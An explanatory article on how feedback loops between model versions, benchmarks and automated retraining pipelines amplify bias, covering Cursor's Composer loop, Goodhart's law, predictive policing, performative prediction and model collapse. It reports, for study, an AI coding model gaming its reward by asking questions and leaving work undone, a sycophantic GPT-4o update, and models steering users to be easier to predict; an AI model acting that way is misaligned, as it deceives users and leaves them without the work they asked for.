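# How feedback loops between model versions, benchmarks and automated pipelines can reinforce bias and hide harm

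## How one model version shapes the next

A feedback loop in AI development occurs when a model's outputs change the data, scores or decisions that shape it or a later model. These loops arise because companies keep replacing their models with new versions. A model version is one trained release of a system, and developers often build it using the text an earlier version wrote, the ratings people gave that version and its test results. Reusing this material can improve a product quickly. It can also turn a small bias in one version, towards some kinds of answer or against some groups of people, into a larger bias in the next, and the developer's own measurements may miss it.

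The pattern is familiar from recommender systems, which choose the videos, products or posts that users see. *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) describes a potentially endless cycle in which users' choices become training data for a recommender, the recommender influences their next choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training. Language models now go through a similar cycle, in some products several times a day.

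### A circle that takes five hours

Cursor, a company that makes a tool for writing software, uses people's reactions to one version of its Composer model to train the next. The company's paper *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) explains how it updates the model, which edits code on request. Cursor releases a version to its users and records how they react. Daily Dose of DS, a site that teaches machine learning, gives the examples of a user keeping the suggested edit or sending a dissatisfied follow-up message. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of words and code) from these exchanges and turns the reactions into a reward signal, the score that reinforcement learning trains a model to raise. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to produce a candidate for the next version. Cursor runs the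 candidate through several sets of tests, including its own CursorBench, to make sure that nothing has become significantly worse. If the results look good, Cursor releases the candidate to users and repeats the cycle, which takes about five hours.

*Retraining* means training a new version of a model on data gathered since the last one. A *benchmark*, such as CursorBench, is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. The *pipeline* is the largely automated process of collecting the data, training the model, testing it and releasing it.

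ChatGPT's feedback loop is slower and involves more people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. For each update, the company first trains the model on ideal answers written by humans "or existing models", so a newer model can learn directly from an older one's text. It then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. After that, it runs automatic tests, has staff try the model, and runs an A/B test, in which users randomly get the old or the new version and the company compares their reactions.

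In a loop like this, the training data, the choice among candidates, and the checks can each strengthen a bias. Suppose, for example, that a coding model has a slight tendency to write web forms that blind people's screen-reading software cannot read.

The training data come from the developers who asked for the forms. Most of them can see, so the form looks right to them and they keep it, and the log records a success. The blind visitor who later fails to fill in the form is not a customer of the coding tool, so its log does not record the failure. If the unreadable forms also have shorter code, and developers keep them slightly more often for that reason, the reward signal trains the next version to write more of them. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) uses the term "feedback loop bias" for the general mechanism, in which upvotes and downvotes train a generative model to favour certain outputs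 and so reinforce the biases it already has.

The developer then chooses the candidate with the highest benchmark score. Suppose the benchmark tests only whether a form submits its data correctly. Two candidates that differ only in accessibility will tie, and a candidate that gains half a point by leaving out the labels that screen readers need will win. One such choice does little damage, but the damage can add up because the developer applies the same rule at every release.

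The checks meant to catch these problems can fail for the same reason the data did. A talk at the AI Engineer (2026) conference described two nested loops. The outer loop turns user feedback and A/B tests into evaluations and harder training problems, and the inner loop improves the model on those. The tests are therefore based on people's reactions to earlier versions. If no user complained about the forms, nobody has a reason to write a test for them, and the clean test report becomes a reason to stop looking. The blind visitor's trouble is a *later-stage harm*, meaning harm to people that appears only after release, often after several versions.

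Jackson and his co-workers at Cursor see live users as a safeguard. They argue that a model that cheats in simulated training just gets a higher score, whereas real people trying to get work done are less forgiving, and each attempted cheat becomes something like a bug report. This is a fair point about harms that users notice and resent, but it is much weaker when the harm falls on someone else or when the user likes the behavior that causes it.

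### Loops that nobody drew on the diagram

Composer's feedback loop is deliberate, but engineers at Google had already described loops that arise by accident. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015) counts feedback loops among the causes of the long-term cost of maintaining machine-learning products, because a system that influences its own updates is hard to predict before release.

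In a *direct loop*, a model influences which data its future versions are trained on. A video recommender does this by default, because users can click only on the videos it shows them, and the next version trains on those clicks.

In a *hidden loop*, two systems influence each other only through their effects on the world. Sculley and his co-authors imagine a web page on which one system selects products and another selects related reviews. An improvement to the reviews changes which products people click on. The product system retrains on the new clicks and shows different products, which changes how people respond to the reviews. Each team can inspect all of its own code and data without finding the loop. The two systems can also belong to different companies. A bug in one investment firm's stock-prediction model can move prices, which changes the trades a rival firm's model makes.

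An *undeclared consumer* is a system that silently uses another system's output. This happens easily when a model writes its predictions to a file or log that other teams can read, and an engineer on a deadline uses the most convenient signal. The blog post *Machine Learning* (2016) quotes an example from a 2014 paper by Sculley's group. A news site has a model that predicts how often readers will click on each headline. Another component, which sets the headlines' type size, starts reading those predictions and enlarges the headlines with high predicted clicks. Larger type attracts more clicks, the extra clicks enter the training data, the retrained model predicts still more clicks, and the type grows again. The team that owns the click model would see its predictions come true and have no obvious reason to suspect a problem.

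Sculley and colleagues add that these loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may when a developer updates its models infrequently. A five-hour cycle therefore has an advantage, because effects appear soon after their causes. But it also allows more than thirty releases in a week, and each could move a little further in the same direction.

### Five parts of a system that a decision can change

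The Google engineers classified feedback loops by the route they take, while *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) classifies them by the part of the system they alter. Its standard case is a system that makes decisions about people. The system records some facts about a person (the features), a model predicts an outcome from those facts, and a decision follows, such as whether to offer a loan or a college place, or what to recommend. The decision can then alter any of five parts of the system, and each loop is named after the part it alters.

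| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Bias it can affect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system | Non-native speakers give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them, and later training data contain mostly native speech | Representation bias: the data do not match the population |
| Individual | The person | News recommendations shift a reader's political opinions | Historical bias: the data are accurate, but earlier unfair treatment shaped the facts they record |
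| Feature | The recorded facts about the person | A repaid loan raises a borrower's credit score, and a default lowers it | Measurement bias: the record fits some groups worse than others |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A lender charges a "risky" borrower more interest, which makes default likelier | Measurement bias |
| Model | The data for training or testing later versions | A lender learns about repayment only from people who received a loan | Representation bias, and evaluation bias if the test data are skewed too |

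The last row matters most for how one version shapes the next. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Stoecker, Bayer and Weber, 2025) describes its two parts for recommenders, where only the items shown to users can receive feedback. Representation bias grows when that feedback is added to the training data. Adding it to the test data also biases the evaluation, because the test then contains mainly the kinds of items the old version already tended to recommend.

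Several loops can run at once, and lending can involve all five. Composer's loop is a model loop by design. It would also become a sampling loop if the developers it served badly cancelled their subscriptions, and an individual loop if those who stayed learned to ask only for what it does well. People may also react on purpose, which Pagan and colleagues call an adversarial loop. When a college publishes its admission rule, some applicants will improve their real qualifications (an individual loop) and others will only drill for the entrance exam (a feature loop). The college's records may look the same in both cases.

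Feedback loops are not harmful by definition. The classification borrows from systems theory, a branch of mathematics that distinguishes reinforcing loops, which amplify a disturbance, from balancing loops, which dampen it. Engineers build both kinds deliberately. A reinforcing loop does not always grow unchecked, because a limit somewhere in the system can contain it. Pagan's team considers it more useful to ask whether the system reaches a stable state and whether that state is desirable.

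### Why a proxy can rise while its goal falls

Every score in these loops is a *proxy metric*, a measurable quantity that developers use in place of the thing they care about. Some proxies are poor from the start. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes an algorithm for finding high-need patients that used healthcare costs as a proxy for health needs, and so favoured white patients over Black patients. Other proxies work well until someone optimises them. A thumbs-up usually goes to a helpful answer, but it can also go to a flattering one, and training moves a model towards whichever earns it more easily. OpenAI believes this weakness contributed to the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025. Composer's reward came partly from the edits the model made, and it lost points for bad ones. Training therefore pushed it to ask clarifying questions instead of making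 risky edits, which left work undone but lost it no points. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized the wording "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* attributes the failure to how people respond to the measure. For example, researchers whose jobs depend on publication counts will change how they publish, and the count then no longer measures what it did before. But selection alone is enough to cause the failure, even if nobody tries to game the measure, as a little algebra can show.

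Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, write the proxy as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the discrepancy, meaning everything else that affects the score. Optimising means keeping only cases in which *M* exceeds a threshold *m*, and then raising *m*. A developer does roughly this by requiring each version to beat the last one's score. A high *M* can come from a high *G* or a high *ξ*, so whether raising *m* mainly selects for one or the other depends on which more often takes extreme values.

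If the goal and the discrepancy both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising as the score rises. Its expected value approaches (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*) times *m*, where *a* is the variance of the goal, *b* that of the discrepancy, and *c* their covariance (how far they move together). With *a* = 4, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, four fifths of each further point on the score is progress on the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign, but the correlation between score and goal still approaches zero among the very top scorers, so the score becomes useless for ranking them.

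The outcome is worse when the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that its extreme values are far more common than extreme values of the goal. A very high score then comes mostly from the discrepancy. In the weak form of the law, the goal stalls below its maximum while the proxy keeps rising. In the strong form, large discrepancies tend to accompany low values of the goal, so each increase in the threshold selects for less of what the developer wanted. The Composer episode resembled the strong form, because the easiest way to protect the reward was to write less code. In practice a developer sees only the sum of *G* and *ξ*, so a rising score looks the same in all of these cases.

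### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical models and simulations can run a loop for many rounds and vary one assumption at a time, but they show only what follows from their assumptions. Controlled experiments, such as A/B tests, can establish that a change caused an effect. On live platforms, they require the company's cooperation and, as *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) notes, cover only short periods, so they are poorly suited to studying harm that builds up over versions. Observational studies and audits can cover real systems and large populations, but they support weaker claims about cause. Developers' own accounts contain details that nobody else has, but the developers decide which ones to publish.

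Pedreschi and colleagues describe the data that would settle most disputes: what the system recommended at each turn of the loop, how users reacted, and how the company then retrained the system. Outsiders usually do not even know how often a platform retrains. Much research leaves out retraining. Stoecker and colleagues cite a survey of research on recommender bias in which 115 of 127 studies tested their methods offline without updating the model, so they could not detect a feedback loop.

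## Mathematical models: when a bias grows, settles or fades

Theorists study feedback loops by reducing an AI system to a few quantities and proving what happens to a bias when the system is retrained repeatedly. Their results range from a bias that fades by itself to one that takes over completely. The outcome depends mostly on how much of the training data the system has not influenced.

### A ceiling that human labels hold in place

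Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, consider a company that trains an image tagger on photos from the internet. Some people tag their photos by hand and others let the tagger do it. Both kinds of photo end up online, where the company collects them to train its next version. At the start, people have labelled all the training data. Each round then adds *m* examples labelled by people and *k* labelled by the latest version, and no examples are ever removed.

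Suppose some of the photos show women who could be either nurses or doctors, and the picture doesn't show which. In the human-labelled data, two thirds of them are nurses. A tagger that always gives the likelier label will label them all as nurses, raising the proportion from two thirds to 100%. A tagger that samples, meaning that it picks labels at random with the frequencies it has learned, will label two thirds of them as nurses, keeping the proportion the same.

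The tagger that amplifies the bias is also the more accurate one. A tagger that always answers "nurse" is right 67% of the time, while one that samples its answers is right only 56% (two thirds squared plus one third squared). A developer who chooses between them by accuracy will choose the one that amplifies the bias. If that tagger then supplies 80% of the new labels, the share of nurses in the training pool rises from 67% towards 93%.

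*Bias amplification* means that a model shows a skew more strongly than the data it was trained on. The *calibration error*, δ, is the gap between the two. Taori and Hashimoto assume that this gap is never larger than δ, whatever labels the training photos carry, and that it does not widen as the dataset grows. They prove that the skew of the model's outputs then stays, on average, within

(*m* + *k*)/*m* × δ

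of the skew in the original human data. If the model supplies 80% of new labels, (*m* + *k*)/*m* is 5, so a calibration error of 2 percentage points can grow to 10 points at most. If it supplies half of them, the ceiling is 4 points. At 99% the formula gives 200 points, which is no ceiling at all.

The number of rounds does not appear in the formula because new human labels correct the pool more strongly the further it has drifted. Suppose the pool has moved *b* points away from the original human data. New model labels can be at most δ points further away than the pool, so adding *k* of them increases the drift in proportion to *k* × δ at most. The *m* new human labels still have the original skew, so they reduce the drift in proportion to *m* × *b*. The two effects balance when *b* reaches (*k*/*m*) × δ, which is the furthest the pool can drift. With four model labels for every human one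 and an error (δ) of 2 points, that limit is 8 points. A model trained on that pool can add 2 more, for a total of 10.

Getting there can take a very long time, because each round's new examples make up a smaller share of the pool. With 50,000 initial examples and 5,000 new ones per round, the exact form of the bound still allows only about 5 points after 90 rounds. A bias that followed this path would grow by an average of 0.03 points per version, and a developer who compared each version only with the previous one would hardly notice.

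The ceiling becomes less useful as δ grows. In the nurse example the calibration error is at least 33 points, so the ceiling is at least five times that, or 165 points, which is too high to be meaningful. Taori and Hashimoto also measure everything against the original human labels, so if people had tagged female doctors as nurses out of prejudice, a tagger that reproduced the prejudice exactly would count as having no amplification.

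### Patrols that produce their own evidence

People kept tagging photos by hand regardless of what the automated tagger did. Police records, by contrast, depend on where officers patrol, because officers find crime mostly in those places. *Predictive policing* software uses those records to direct where officers go next.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) represents this with an urn model from probability theory. The urn holds one red ball for each crime on record in area A and one black ball for each in area B. Every day someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the town's only officer to the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn. The aim is for each area's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

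When crime is equally common in both areas, the patrols settle at a random split rather than the even one they should reach. The probabilities of the possible splits follow a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on how many balls of each colour the urn starts with. If it starts with one of each, every split from 0 to 100% is equally likely. A longer starting record makes the split more predictable but no fairer. Two Oakland districts in the group's data had 609 and 379 incidents on record. An urn that started with those numbers would almost certainly settle on sending between 58% and 65% of patrols to the first district, even if crime was equally common in both.

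When crime rates differ, the outcome is worse and no longer random. If a visit to A turns up a crime 10% of the time and a visit to B 11% of the time, all patrols eventually go to B, whatever the urn held at the start.

This happens because the loop counts the same small difference repeatedly. With equal patrols, 10 out of every 21 new records (47.6%) come from A, which matches A's true share of the crime. But if the patrols then follow those records, A gets fewer visits as well as fewer discoveries per visit. Crimes that happen in A while the officer is in B go unrecorded, so A's share of the next records falls to 45.2%.

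This can take a long time, though. With rates this close, if an urn starts with 100 balls of each colour, it typically takes thousands of new records before B gets even 60% of the patrols. The shift is faster when the rates differ more or old records expire sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran 1,000-day simulations in which old records gradually expired, using estimates of 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day for the two Oakland districts. All the patrols ended up in the busier district, whose fair share was 56.7%.

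Residents also report crimes, and in this model their reports do not depend on where the officer is. Let *p* be A's true share of the crime. In the long run, A's share of the patrols is

*x* = (1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − *p*κ].

Here κ (kappa) compares the two sources of data. Its numerator is the weight of residents' reports times the sum of the two crime rates. Its denominator is the weight of the officer's discoveries times the difference between the rates. If each source carries half the weight, κ = (0.5 × 21)/(0.5 × 1) = 21, and A gets 46.4% of patrols instead of 47.6%. If reports carry 5% of the weight, κ is about 1.1, and A gets 29%.

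So reports at half weight nearly fix the problem when the areas are similar. They help less when the areas differ, which is when the software would be most useful to a police force. If the crime rate is 10% in area A and 20% in the other area, A should get 33% of patrols but gets 27%.

Ensign and colleagues correct the bias by discarding some of the officer's records. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes found there and 10% of those found in B. Suppose both areas have a crime rate of 10%. In 100 days the officer finds about nine crimes in A and one in B. After the discards, an average of 0.9 remain from each, so the records are again proportional to the true rates. Survey statisticians make an equivalent correction when they give less weight to people who were more likely to be sampled. Residents' reports don't need this filter, but those from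 the area the officer did not visit must count in full.

The correction works on the data alone, so a police force could apply it without changing the software. The group tested it on an implementation of PredPol, a commercial system. Over simulated years, the uncorrected predictions varied widely from run to run, while the corrected ones stayed around the right ratio, though still with a lot of noise. The bigger weakness is that the correction assumes officers' discoveries and residents' reports both track the true crime rate, an assumption the group calls crucial. If people in one area distrust the police and rarely call, the correction may fail.

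### The Oakland simulation

The urn model was partly meant to explain an earlier result. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland's police records of drug crime. They estimated actual drug use by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two areas with largely non-white and low-income residents had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them.

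For each day of 2011, the algorithm picked locations for extra policing. Its choices would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal. Here the algorithm carried an existing bias into new decisions. There was no feedback, because the simulated patrols did not yet change any records.

To simulate a feedback loop, Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and added the extra crimes to the next day's data. The gap between the predicted crime rate in the targeted places and the rate elsewhere kept growing, compared with a run without the extra crimes.

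Critics objected that people do not always take drugs at home, where the estimates placed drug use, and that PredPol did not predict drug crime. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, on the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's site, that the authors had chosen drug crime because health surveys offer an independent measure of it. She is right that the feedback result does not depend on accurate estimates of drug use, but it does depend on the 20%, which was assumed rather than measured.

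The Markup (2021), a news outlet, notes that the study used no predictions from actual deployments. It also reports that, in a later study, PredPol's founders found about the same arrest rate for people of colour in Los Angeles whether the software or human analysts chose the hot spots. This is evidence that the software was no worse than the analysts, but both could still have been subject to a feedback loop. Lum and Isaac point out that analysts have often relied on the same police data.

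Newer work is also limited to simulation. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) compares three algorithms in a simulation of Baltimore. In an example with 40 officers, patrols were less evenly spread on day 300 than on the first day.

### Accurate about a world it helped to make

A patrol changes which crimes are recorded, but some predictions change the outcome itself. When a lender charges a borrower more interest because a model rates them as risky, the borrower becomes more likely to default. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call such predictions performative and offer a general theory of what happens when a developer keeps retraining a model on the results.

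In this theory, people react to the model a developer releases, so the data collected afterwards depend on that model. A model is at a *stable point* if no other model would fit the data from its release better. Retraining on those data then returns the same model, and the developer has no reason to change anything.

A simplified version of the paper's example shows how repeated retraining can settle on a stable forecast. A coin lands heads 60% of the time when the published forecast is 50%, and each point added to the forecast raises the chance of heads by 0.3 points. The developer starts with a forecast of 50%, observes 60% heads, and retrains. The new forecast of 60% raises the chance of heads to 63%, and the next forecast, 63%, raises it to 63.9%. The process settles at 64.3%, where the forecast equals the actual chance of heads.

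Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always reaches a single stable point if

ε < γ/β.

The sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit. β is how strongly a shift in the data can change the direction in which training pushes the parameters. The loss is the penalty for errors that training tries to minimise, and γ is its curvature, which is large when the loss rises steeply around the best model. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.5, ten rounds remove at least 99.9% of the distance.

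If people react too strongly to a forecast, there may be no stable forecast for retraining to reach. Suppose an event never happens when the forecast is 50% or higher, and always happens when it is lower. With each retraining, the forecast then alternates between 0% and 100% forever. Traffic forecasts can have a milder form of this problem, since drivers crowd onto whichever road is forecast to be empty.

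A stable model can still be bad. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data there "do not refute the optimality of the model". All the developer's data come from the world under this model, so they don't show what would happen under another.

In an extreme case, a school's teachers follow a model's forecasts so closely when dividing their attention that each pupil's chance of passing equals the forecast. If the model gives every pupil 50%, half of them pass. The forecast is correct on average for boys, girls and any other group, but it does not distinguish one pupil from another. If the model gives every pupil 0%, they all fail, and if it gives every pupil 100%, they all pass. It makes no errors in either case, so an accuracy test would rate the two models equally. All three models are stable.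 Hospital predictions can also come true in this way when doctors hold back treatment from patients with poor forecasts.

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a developer can always efficiently find forecasts that match the outcomes those forecasts influence, for a wide range of subgroups, even if people react abruptly and irregularly. He also proves that such forecasts can explain none of the variation in outcomes, and can have the largest error of any available model when each model is judged on the data it would itself produce. A calibration test, which checks whether events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, would not reveal either problem.

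Smooth convergence does not guarantee a good result either. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs an example in which retraining converges to the worst model available. This happens when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β, so the condition for convergence still holds. The 2020 paper proves that stable and optimal models are close together when predictions barely influence the data, but Miller and colleagues reply that in many settings the loss is so sensitive to changes in the data that this guarantee becomes empty.

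"Optimal" here means only the lowest loss for the developer. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, a model can reduce its loss by *learning*, which means fitting people as they are, or by *steering*, which means changing people so that they are easier to fit. In the coin example, the forecast with the lowest squared error is 75%, although heads then comes up only 67.5% of the time. It beats the honest forecast of 64.3% because it pushes the coin further from fifty-fifty, where it is easier to predict. A platform that minimised its loss this way would have escaped the echo chamber by manipulating its users.

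### Dropping the assumptions

The condition for convergence limits the theory to models that only weakly influence their data, so it hardly applies to a recommender that decides what millions of people watch. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) removes that limit for a large class of systems. Hardt's example is a platform that predicts how long people will watch a video. The watch time depends partly on the video's quality, which is a *stable signal* because the model cannot change it, and partly on the prediction, because the platform features videos with high predicted watch times more prominently.

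If quality accounts for 10% of the outcome and the prediction for 90%, each retraining keeps 90% of the previous error. After 22 rounds, only a tenth of the original error is left, and the ranking reflects quality. A strong enough influence from the prediction would instead make the error grow with each retraining. The developer can prevent this by penalising large predictions, a common technique called regularisation. The predictions are then the wrong size, but they still rank the videos correctly.

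In the urn model, a one-point difference in crime rates ends with every patrol in one area because an area without patrols adds no data. In Hardt's model, by contrast, the quality of every video contributes to the data in every round. Adding residents' reports gives the urn model a stable signal too, and the share of patrols in each area then settles between 0 and 100%.

Hardt's result about the ranking also depends on predictions influencing every outcome equally. Suppose one video would earn 6 minutes on its merits and another 5, and that the prediction adds 50% of its value to the better video's minutes and 80% to the other's. The predictions settle at 6/(1 − 0.5) = 12 minutes and 5/(1 − 0.8) = 25 minutes, so the worse video permanently ranks higher. Predictions that influence some groups of people more than others could reverse the groups' order in the same way.

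For language models, Hardt calculates how fast an inherited bias fades when each round mixes fresh human text with *synthetic data*, meaning text written by earlier versions. The calculation assumes that each version reproduces its training data exactly, with zero calibration error. If 80% of the data are synthetic and the developer discards everything from earlier rounds, the bias shrinks by a fifth per round, and about 11% of it remains after ten. But developers rarely discard data. If they keep everything and add text in the same proportions, the pool has to grow about 32-fold before the bias halves, and about 100,000-fold before it falls to a tenth. Keeping old data therefore slows the fading of a bias, just as it slows the growth of one in Taori and Hashimoto's pool.

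These reassuring results all require data on every kind of case. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine what happens when the developer learns outcomes only for the people it accepts. Their proof uses a small example that can be read as a story about loans. Nine tenths of the applicants belong to one type and one tenth to another, and all of them would repay. The lender's simple scoring rule can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's. The rule starts with a slight preference for the smaller group, and the lender accepts only them. They all repay, so retraining strengthens the preference until the rule is as extreme as the lender allows. The lender then rejects nine out of ten good applicants and records no defaults. Complete data would have led it to treat both types alike.

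The missing outcomes are enough to cause the failure in this example, even though nobody reacts to the model. Valdrighi and colleagues propose that the lender use what it knows about each person it rejected to set a lower and an upper limit on their chance of repayment, then train the model against the worst case within those limits. This keeps the model within a bounded distance of the stable point that full data would give. In a simulated lending market, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. However, the guarantee is weak when the limits are loose, and a lender that has always rejected a certain group may have little basis for setting tight ones.

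Other assumptions matter less dramatically. Taori and Hashimoto hold the inputs fixed, so the tagger affects the labels but not what people photograph. That is plausible for photos and much less so for a chatbot, whose users learn what to ask it. Performative prediction lets the inputs change, but its basic form assumes that the same model always produces the same data, whenever the developer releases it. A borrower refused by one version would therefore be no worse off when applying to the next. Hardt allows people's reactions to vary from round to round and finds that the starting model's influence still fades if the feedback stays weak enough, although the system may then never settle at a single point.

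Retraining can make a model more or less fair. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, cites work by Mishler and Dalmasso in which a model that was fair in training became unfair after people reacted to it. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) describes a proposal by Jin and colleagues for loss functions that let repeated retraining reduce unfairness.

The basic versions of all these theories include only one model, and nobody corrects it. Taori and Hashimoto leave to future work how loops between several systems behave and which outputs people choose to post. In their setup, human labels arrive at a steady rate regardless of the tagger's mistakes. An editor who fixed bad tags would weaken the loop, and users who shared only the tags they liked could strengthen it.

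A developer could also try to measure the strength of the feedback directly. In Hardt's equations, it is the ratio of one change in the predictions to the change before it. The coin forecast rose by 3 points in one retraining and by 0.9 in the next, so the ratio is 0.9/3, or 0.3, which is the value assumed in the example. With real data, this works only if nothing else changed between the two retrainings.

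## Experiments that train models on their predecessors' outputs

Researchers can create a feedback loop in the laboratory by training a model, having it label or write new data, training the next model on the result, and repeating the process. These experiments measure the size and direction of a real network's errors, which the mathematical models had to assume. Because the training must be repeated many times, most of them use small models. A bias grows to nearly 100% in some experiments, barely changes in others, and fades in many. The outcome depends on the share of human data and on whether each new model starts from scratch or continues from the previous model's weights.

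### Dogs, cooks and quotation marks

Taori and Hashimoto tested their upper bound on bias in three settings, with three runs of each. In the first, they trained a classifier on 50,000 small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. In each round, they added 5,000 more pictures, some labeled by the latest classifier, and trained a new classifier from scratch. After 90 rounds with the model labeling 80% of the new pictures, the share it classified as dogs had risen by 0.8 percentage points. When it labeled half of them, the share rose by 0.3 points.

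Accuracy improved over the same 90 rounds, by 1.6 points in the first case and 2.4 in the second, because the training set grew tenfold. A developer who watched only accuracy would have seen steady progress. The bias stayed small partly because a classifier with more data matches the frequencies in that data more closely. When the researchers trained each round on a random 50,000 of the accumulated pictures instead of all of them, the bias grew more and came closer to the ceiling.

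The second setting produced a much larger bias. The imSitu dataset contains photos of people doing things, and a model has to name the activity and the people and objects involved. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities, such as cooking, in which human labellers had marked 60 to 80% of the people as female, with an average of 70%. The first model, trained only on human labels, already answered "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% when 80% of the labels came from models and 95% when half did. For activities in which people had labelled only 20 to 40% as female, the model's figure fell below 10%. Because the two shifts were in opposite directions, an average over all the photos could hide both.

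Most of the increase came from ordinary training on human labels, which added 20 points before the loop began. The 16 rounds of feedback added seven more, and could have added at most ten because the first model was already at 90%.

In the third setting, GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, completed sentences from the web. In each round, the model supplied 80% of the new text, and training restarted from the original GPT-2. The researchers compared two ways of generating text. *Sampling* picks each word at random from the more likely candidates, weighted by the model's probabilities. *Beam search* looks for the most probable continuation as a whole, so it resembles the tagger that always answers "nurse". To measure repetition, the researchers counted quotation marks, which GPT-2 tended to overuse when it repeated itself. After 13 rounds, the average number per completion had risen from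 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search.

The beam-search figure exceeded the theoretical upper bound. Taori and Hashimoto had calculated that bound from the first model's calibration error, so later models were not guaranteed to stay within it. A developer who estimates a safe limit from one version likewise risks later versions exceeding it.

Toxic language became less common. It appeared in 23% of the human completions and 14.5% of the first model's. As later models trained on earlier models' outputs, the rate stayed at 14.5% with sampling and fell to 11.5% with beam search. The loop strengthened whatever tendency the model had relative to its data, which here was to produce less toxic language, a change most people would welcome.

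As a remedy, Taori and Hashimoto also tried training GPT-2 for five times as long, until it overfitted. Earlier research on image classifiers had found that a network that fits its training data almost perfectly tends to reproduce the frequencies in that data, even when it always gives its most likely answer. After the longer training, the final models averaged 0.8 quotation marks with beam search, instead of 5.7. But the model became much worse at predicting unseen text, and its *perplexity* on such text rose from 32 to 599. A perplexity of 32 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words. A quarter of the model's five-word sequences also appeared in its training data, compared with 11% before. The result supports the theory, but a developer could hardly release such a model.

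### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, removed the human data that Taori and Hashimoto had kept. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a replacement for the whole dataset, and trained the next model on that replacement. They ran the experiment five times, and perplexity on real Wikipedia text worsened from 20 to 28 over the generations.

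*Model collapse* is the gradual loss of the original data's variety when generative models train on their predecessors' outputs. Rare things disappear first. Suppose each generation trains on 1,000 examples from the previous model, and one of the first 1,000 is in a certain dialect. The next 1,000 examples have a 37% chance of containing none of it, in which case no later model can learn it. After ten generations, the chance that the dialect has vanished is about 84%.

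This happens even if every model copies the frequencies in its data perfectly. The tagger that samples its labels kept the share of nurses at two thirds, but only on average. If it trained only on its own labels, the share would change at random until the tagger called everyone a nurse or everyone a doctor. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the probability of each outcome equals the label's original share, which is two thirds for nurses and one third for doctors.

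For common things, this wandering is extremely slow. One measure of variety is the chance that two random examples have different labels. With 1,000 examples per generation, that chance takes about 700 generations to halve, and with a million examples it takes about 700,000. The damage to OPT-125m within a few generations therefore probably came more from two other causes the paper lists, the network's limited capacity and imperfect training. The researchers also generated text by beam search, which had increased repetition in GPT-2.

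In a second version of the experiment, each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, and performance declined only slightly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues built on this idea in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), arguing that collapse comes from replacing old data with new, and that developers can avoid it by keeping the human data and adding the synthetic data to it.

By 2026 researchers largely agreed about the two extremes but still disagreed about the mixtures of real and synthetic data in between. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data keeps training stable. *Context Collapse* (2026) recommends mixing synthetic data with real data rather than replacing the real data, but also cites a proof by Dohmatob and colleagues that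 as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. The two proofs are compatible because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Part of the disagreement is about terminology. Schaeffer and colleagues, also cited in *Context Collapse*, complain that researchers use "model collapse" for several different failures.

Whether a real pipeline replaces old data or accumulates it depends on where the data come from. A developer who collects web text again each year accumulates data, because most old human-written pages stay online. Retraining only on last month's user logs is closer to replacing it.

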